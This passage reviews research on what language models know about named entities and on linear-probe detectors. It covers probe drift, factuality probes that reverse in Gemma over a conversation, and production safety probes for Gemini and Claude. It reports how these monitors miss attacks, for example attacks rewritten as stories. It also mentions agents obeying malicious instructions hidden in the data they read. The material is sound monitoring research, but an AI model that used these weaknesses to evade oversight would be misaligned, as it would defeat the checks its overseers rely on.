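Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, tested whether correct answers require more than associations between names. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "Paris is the capital of ...", and let it choose only from a list of suitable answers, in this case countries. They also took FastText's static vector for "Paris" and chose the country with the most similar vector. FastText got 41.2% right and BERT 39.6%. Without the facts that were easy to guess from the name, the scores were 33.4% and 30.7%.

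The FastText method does not use the relation, so it would give the same city for a person's place of birth and place of death if both questions had the same list of possible answers. Its success shows that many questions in the test could be answered by finding a closely associated name. Dufter and colleagues acknowledge that the list of candidates helped FastText in the comparison, because BERT can often infer without it that the answer should be, for example, a country. FastText also needed a large vocabulary to beat BERT. It scored 41.2% with a million items, but its score fell to 39.9% with 500,000 (barely ahead of BERT), 37.7% with 250,000 (behind BERT) and 16.4% with 30,000 (far behind).

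Modern models don't need such a list, so the result doesn't show how much they know. The comparison is still useful as a control. To claim that a model knows Georgia's capital, rather than merely associating "Georgia" with "Tbilisi", a researcher should also ask questions about Georgia whose answers are other cities.

### The same fact under another name

In their study of alternative names, Nishida and colleagues ran a preliminary test that shows how much the standard for "knowing" matters. They asked Pythia-12B for the same facts using an entity's Wikipedia title and using another name, for a total of 14,489 pairs of questions.

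| | Right under the other name | Wrong under the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the title | 4,285 | 2,821 |
| Wrong under the title | 608 | 6,775 |

The model was right under the title in 49% of pairs. It was right under at least one of the two names in 53%, but under both in only 30%. When it was right under the title, it was wrong under the other name about 40% of the time.

Not all of these failures mean that the model couldn't connect the names. The alternative names in the main dataset include bare surnames and abbreviations, which may also refer to other people or things. Nishida and colleagues removed any name that exactly matched another entity's Wikidata label, but this wouldn't remove every ambiguous surname.

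They also asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names belonged to the same entity, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It said yes to only 33% of matching pairs, and its accuracy averaged over matching and non-matching pairs was 52%, close to chance. Yet the frequency results described earlier suggest that its factual knowledge is partly shared between names. For questions that used the title, the entity's total frequency still weakly predicted accuracy after controlling for the title's own frequency (partial correlation 0.15), while the title's frequency had no such independent effect. So a model may draw on text about an entity under several names without being able to say that the names are equivalent.

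Ambiguous names can cause the opposite problem, where a model knows the facts but applies them to the wrong thing. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tested models on names such as "Apple", limited to those for which the models could give information about both meanings. Even when the prompt specified the meaning, as in "the founding year for company Apple", the models used the right one only 90.5% of the time. More recent models can also misidentify the kind of thing a name refers to. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), whose tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that people's names are more likely to be labelled as locations when they resemble place names.

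### A worked case: David Guetta and Jack Back

Pythia-12B's answers about David Guetta ("DJ") and Jack Back ("actor") are real. Suppose, in addition, that someone runs Sakata and colleagues' clustering test on 20 mentions of him, of which 18 say "David Guetta" and two say "Jack Back". The 18 are all closest to his average, along with no other entity's mentions, while the two are closest to the averages of other people. The purity of his group is 18/18, or 1, and its inverse purity is 18/20, or 0.9, so

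$$F_1=\frac{2\times 1\times 0.9}{1+0.9}\approx 0.95$$

Guetta passes the test easily, even though every mention of his less common name, Jack Back, failed. The high score is therefore compatible with the wrong answer about Jack Back. Reporting the result separately for each name would have revealed the problem.

Now suppose that all 20 mentions are closest to his average. The model could still answer "actor", because the sentences in the clustering test may have mentioned nightclubs or records. The question "What is Jack Back's occupation?" has no such clues. A researcher can look for the cause by taking the hidden state at "Back" from the question itself:

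- If it is far from Guetta's average, the other sentences probably identified him through their context, and the name alone isn't enough.
- If it is close, the researcher can replace it with the state at "Guetta" from the other question, at the same layer. If the answer changes to "DJ", the original state lacked something that the model needs to retrieve his occupation, despite being in the right group.
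- If the answer is still "actor", the model may be relying on other tokens or layers, and the cause remains unclear.

The answer "actor" might also be a guess. Pythia-12B gave the same answer for the misspelled name of the baseball player Stan Coveleski, so it may produce a common occupation when it doesn't recognise a name. In that case, it hasn't confused Jack Back with a particular actor.

The evidence supports the claims that Pythia-12B can give Guetta's occupation when asked about him by his usual name, and that it groups his mentions in the sentences tested. It doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, because the model answered correctly when his usual name was used. Nor does it show that the model treats Jack Back as a different person, since it might answer correctly if asked who Jack Back is. The failure involves one fact, one name and one wording of the question, and a different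 wording could change the result.

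## Can one fixed detector follow a concept across contexts?

A detector for a concept is usually a linear probe that is trained once and then run with fixed weights while the model works. The hidden states it reads still change. Context moves a word's vector, some features respond to several senses of a word, and the direction that marks a distinction can change from layer to layer. A detector that passed its original tests can therefore fail late in a long conversation, or on a text that uses a familiar word in another sense.

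### From labelled texts to an alarm

Building a detector typically takes five steps:

1. Collect texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, and label them.
2. Run the model on each text and record a hidden state from a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear probe on these states, which gives weights $w$ and a constant $b$.
4. Apply the same weights to the hidden state $h_t$ at each token $t$ of a new text, which gives a score $p_t=\sigma(w\cdot h_t+b)$.
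5. Combine the token scores, for example by taking their mean or maximum, and raise an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

The threshold determines the detection rate, which is the share of texts containing the concept that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of texts without the concept that it flags. Lowering the threshold increases both rates.

Many studies instead report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can have a high AUC and still be useless at the false-alarm rate its users can accept. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tried to predict whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in the data it was reading. One detector had an AUC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for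 a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

### Four concepts in short stories

The choice of labelled texts determines what a detector learns. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built detectors for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new texts for each, one with the concept and one without. In one ambition pair, a speaker aims to reach a million followers, and in the other, a speaker needs the followers to see something. GPT-4o then relabelled all the texts, and the researchers kept only pairs whose two labels differed. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept.

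They trained linear probes on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. To find out how small a probe could be, they compressed the hidden states before training. The table shows the probes' accuracy for ambition at layer 15. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | No compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 80% | 83% | 91% |
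| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76% | 78% | 82% | 89% |

Such small probes have little capacity to memorise examples, so the hidden states must contain something that separates the texts. That difference may be mostly vocabulary. A probe on the average of Llama's starting vectors, which contain no information from context, was 87% accurate. The two texts in a pair have similar sentence structures but different words, and the probe can probably infer many of the labels from words like "aim".

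Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on randomised labels, and accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50%. They take this as evidence that the probes don't learn the concepts by themselves, but a probe trained on random labels should score about 50% on real ones however much it memorises. Hewitt and Liang's control task avoids this problem because its test labels follow the same random assignment as its training labels.

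The researchers then applied the probes to longer texts. For each concept, they generated 50 stories of 32 sentences. Each story has three paragraphs joined by two sentences, and the concept appears only in those two sentences. In Llama-3-8B, the average score at each word's last token rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell below it afterwards. When the researchers averaged the hidden states of all the words so far, the pattern disappeared, because the many words without the concept outweighed the few with it.

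The average over 50 stories doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm in individual stories. If a sentence without the concept scored 0.9 in ten stories and 0.1 in the other forty, its average would be only 0.26, even though the detector was wrong in a fifth of the stories. The published curves also smooth the scores over ten words.

GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training and test texts, so the accuracies may not hold for texts that people write. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time on at least 360 examples per concept, but the human labellers were students, and some examples were a matter of opinion. The stories also weren't designed to mislead the detector. For example, a sentence about a yacht called *Ambition* would test whether the detector responds to the concept or only to the word.

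### When a factuality detector reverses

Even a detector that ignores misleading words can fail if the model represents the same statement differently later in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and recorded the hidden state at that word. They then trained a linear probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. The probe's weights define a "factuality direction".

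Let $\phi(q,a)$ be the probe's score, before conversion to a probability, for answer $a$ to question $q$. If $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the non-factual one, the margin for a set of questions is

$$\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right]$$

Suppose a probe gives the factual answer to a question a score of 3 and the other answer a score of −2. The question adds the difference, 5, to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe ranks the wrong answer as more factual.

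When Lampinen and colleagues told the model it was "opposite day" and gave just two examples of reversed answers, the margin for basic science questions became negative. Because the probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, they trained a new one on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to pick out the factual answer in both cases.

They tested the new probe after two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

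| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Both conversations were existing scripts that the researchers replayed as if Gemma had written them. A consciousness conversation that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect. The 12-billion-parameter version changed somewhat less, and the 4-billion version hardly changed, though it may just be worse at using a long conversation. The evidence comes from only a few conversations, and the results for the consciousness questions depend on accepting the researchers' view of which answer is factual.

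A detector's false-alarm rate can also change when the margin doesn't. In the consciousness conversation, all the answers' scores shifted towards "non-factual". If a factual answer's score of 3 and a non-factual answer's score of −2 both fell by 4, the margin would still be 5, but a detector with a threshold of 0 would now flag both answers.

### Role-play, changed belief or the wrong direction?

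Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations, even though one story was about a language model becoming conscious. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the scores partway back.

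The conversation may instead have changed what the model believes, which would explain why the internal scores and the answers changed together. But it would be strange for a belief to reverse with every turn of an argument.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides better evidence about belief, and also tests how firmly models hold to a claim. The researchers had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and used truth probes to score false statements those figures would have accepted. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B on examples of a character's answers raised the scores by only 0.05. When someone challenged one of the false statements, the model stood by it 14% of the time.

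They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. After this training, false statements about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The model defended false statements 56% of the time and used them in later reasoning 82% of the time, compared with 34% for the historical characters. By these measures, some training changes more than the role a model plays.

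These results also make the reversals in Gemma harder to explain, because Sturgeon and colleagues found that merely prompting a model to play a character had little effect on its truth scores. The two studies used different models, and one read the states at "Yes" or "No" while the other read them at the end of a full statement. In Gemma's conversations, the model also appeared to have made the false claims itself. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. Challenging Gemma's answers after the chakras conversation would at least show whether it defends them.

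Third, the direction may never have represented factuality. Adding the opposite-day examples rules out only one alternative, that the direction represented the answer the model was supposed to give. A direction for "what the current speaker would say" could still pass that test if the model treats opposite day as a game in which the speaker's real views stay the same.

An intervention offers some support for this reading. Lampinen and colleagues found a related direction in the model's states just before the answer. Adding it made the model more likely to say yes when there was no earlier conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but more likely to say no after the chakras conversation. The direction's effect therefore depends on context, but one conversation would not have been enough to predict how.

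The role-play explanation and the idea that the direction was wrongly labelled could both be right, since a direction that tracks the current speaker's view would change whenever the role did. In either case, a lie detector based on this probe would accept false claims about chakras just when the model was making them.

### How ambiguity multiplies false alarms

Reversals may be rare, but false alarms are a problem even for a detector that works as intended, because most texts don't contain the concept. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 texts contains it and that the detector catches 95% of these. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of texts with the concept, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

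$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this to 100,000 texts, of which 100 contain the concept.

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

Ambiguity can easily account for the difference between the last two rows. Suppose that someone is using a detector for the country Georgia to search a US newspaper's archive. It has a false-alarm rate of 1% on texts that don't use the name. Of the texts that aren't about the country, 5% mention the US state, and the detector flags 81% of those. The overall false-alarm rate is then

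$$0.95\times 1\%+0.05\times 81\%=5\%$$

Precision falls from 8.7% to 1.9%, although the detector is no worse on ordinary texts. The detector can also miss articles that use a name it doesn't recognise. If a tenth of the articles about the country called it only "Sakartvelo" and the detector missed them all, the detection rate would fall from 95% to 85.5%.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how many checks a detector makes. Gao points out that a 5% rate per check becomes $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, over ten independent checks. A detector that raises an alarm if any token scores above the threshold makes one check per token. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% for texts of 1,000 tokens, it could wrongly flag only about 1 token in 100,000 if errors were independent. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the actual limit is less strict, but longer texts still produce more false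 alarms.

### Detectors on real traffic

Google DeepMind ran into both problems while developing detectors for cyberattack requests to its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes and chose their thresholds on short inputs, then tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. The table shows some of the results.

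| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short, harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Sum of 20 maxima, each from a different scoring rule | 0% | 82.1% | 6.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |

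Taking the mean score over all tokens fails for the same reason as the running average in the stories. If 100 tokens of an attack each score 4 before conversion to a probability, and the other 899,900 tokens each score −1, the mean is −0.999. Taking the maximum avoids this but gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to be wrong. Kramár and colleagues found a good compromise, which they chose for further tests, in averaging over short stretches and taking the highest result. This design still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

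In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic uses a linear probe as the first of two stages. The probe checks every exchange for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, which is fewer than 1 in 100 of those the probe passed on. This is acceptable because a false alarm at the first stage only leads to some extra computation. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that a moving-average probe in this role could reduce computation more than tenfold, but had not tested it against people trying to evade it.

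If the second stage also caught 95% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the 8.7% precision in the earlier example would rise to about 90%. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated errors, which is doubtful for ambiguous words because the same word could cause errors in both. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a language model gave less closely related scores than two language models did. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

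### Transfer to new texts and new models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested linear probes for detecting harmful requests in four models. The training set, XSTest, deliberately uses alarming words in both harmless and harmful requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. On kinds of prompts left out of training, the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that used only the text, so the probes must have used more than the alarming words.

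This advantage shrank on a second set of prompts from other sources, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so the false-alarm rate in use would depend heavily on how many such prompts people send. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in the second set.

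The probes also transferred to later models built from the same base, though their ranking of prompts transferred better than their threshold. The AUC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. But on the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

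Other studies also found that probes do worse on data unlike their training data. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations. On long texts, probes trained on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long texts. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) concludes that probes for false medical answers work within a dataset but aren't reliable enough across datasets to serve as a standalone safety check.

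In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B's activations flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts when tested on datasets it wasn't trained on. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered this to 3.7%, but detection of openly harmful requests fell from 69.7% to 64.7%. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful would rise only from 1.0% to 1.7%.

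### Which remedies help?

**Varied training contexts** help when the added contexts resemble those where the detector will be used. For one of Kramár and colleagues' probes, adding long inputs to the training data cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, although training cost 22 times as much. The range of the data may matter more than the amount. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compares detectors for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction following, and concludes that coverage explains why some needed more data than others. But developers can only include contexts they think of, and training on opposite-day prompts did not prevent the reversal in the chakras conversation.

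Tests on ambiguous words show where a detector will fail, though they don't improve it. The false-alarm rate on texts about Georgia the US state should appear separately from the rate on other texts, because an overall rate depends on how many of the test texts are about the state. Tsatsos's results suggest taking ambiguous texts from several sources, since probes that handled XSTest's homonyms still flagged many harmless prompts written in a different way.

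Using several layers made Anthropic's probe harder to evade. The version that read every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks, and versions with fewer layers did worse. But using several layers wouldn't necessarily prevent reversals, because combining layers that all reverse together would give the same wrong answer. In Gemma, reversals appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as the probe could identify factual answers, and continued through the later layers.

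**Recalibration** means choosing a new threshold using recent texts. It can correct a shift in all the scores, but not a reversal, because no threshold helps if false answers score higher than true ones. It also needs a lot of data. Gao gives the smallest number of independent harmless texts, $m$, that can support a threshold for a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, if the chance of exceeding that rate is to be at most $\delta$:

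$$m\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\delta=0.05$, guaranteeing a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 59 texts, a 1% rate at least 299, and a 0.1% rate at least 2,995. The guarantee holds only if later texts come from the same source. In the test with AI agents, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%.

Someone also has to notice when a new threshold is needed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) detected 91.5% of changes in the incoming texts and raised an alarm in 5.6% of comparison runs without a change. It monitored four text classifiers, so the rates might differ for probes that read hidden states.

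**Linking mentions before scoring** would address ambiguity directly. The system would ignore alarms from mentions that an entity linker had assigned to the US state. If this removed 90% of the false alarms about the state in the newspaper example, but also 5% of the correct alarms, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to about 1.4% and precision would rise from 1.9% to 6.3%. Linking could also help with "Sakartvelo" if the system checked every mention of the country, not just those the probe had flagged.

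None of these studies tested that combination. Obeso and colleagues came closest, giving each name or date the highest score of any of its tokens. Their best probes caught about 70% of invented items in long texts at a 10% false-alarm rate. They didn't link the names to a knowledge base, and an invented person would have no entry to link to.

A linker would make its own errors, and Pengpun and colleagues found that such errors are most common for rare entities. It might also need the words that come after a name, so it could not always run while a model was still writing. It can help only with concepts that have names and knowledge-base entries. Ambition, for example, has no list of mentions to link, and "Do you experience qualia?" contains no ambiguous name to resolve.
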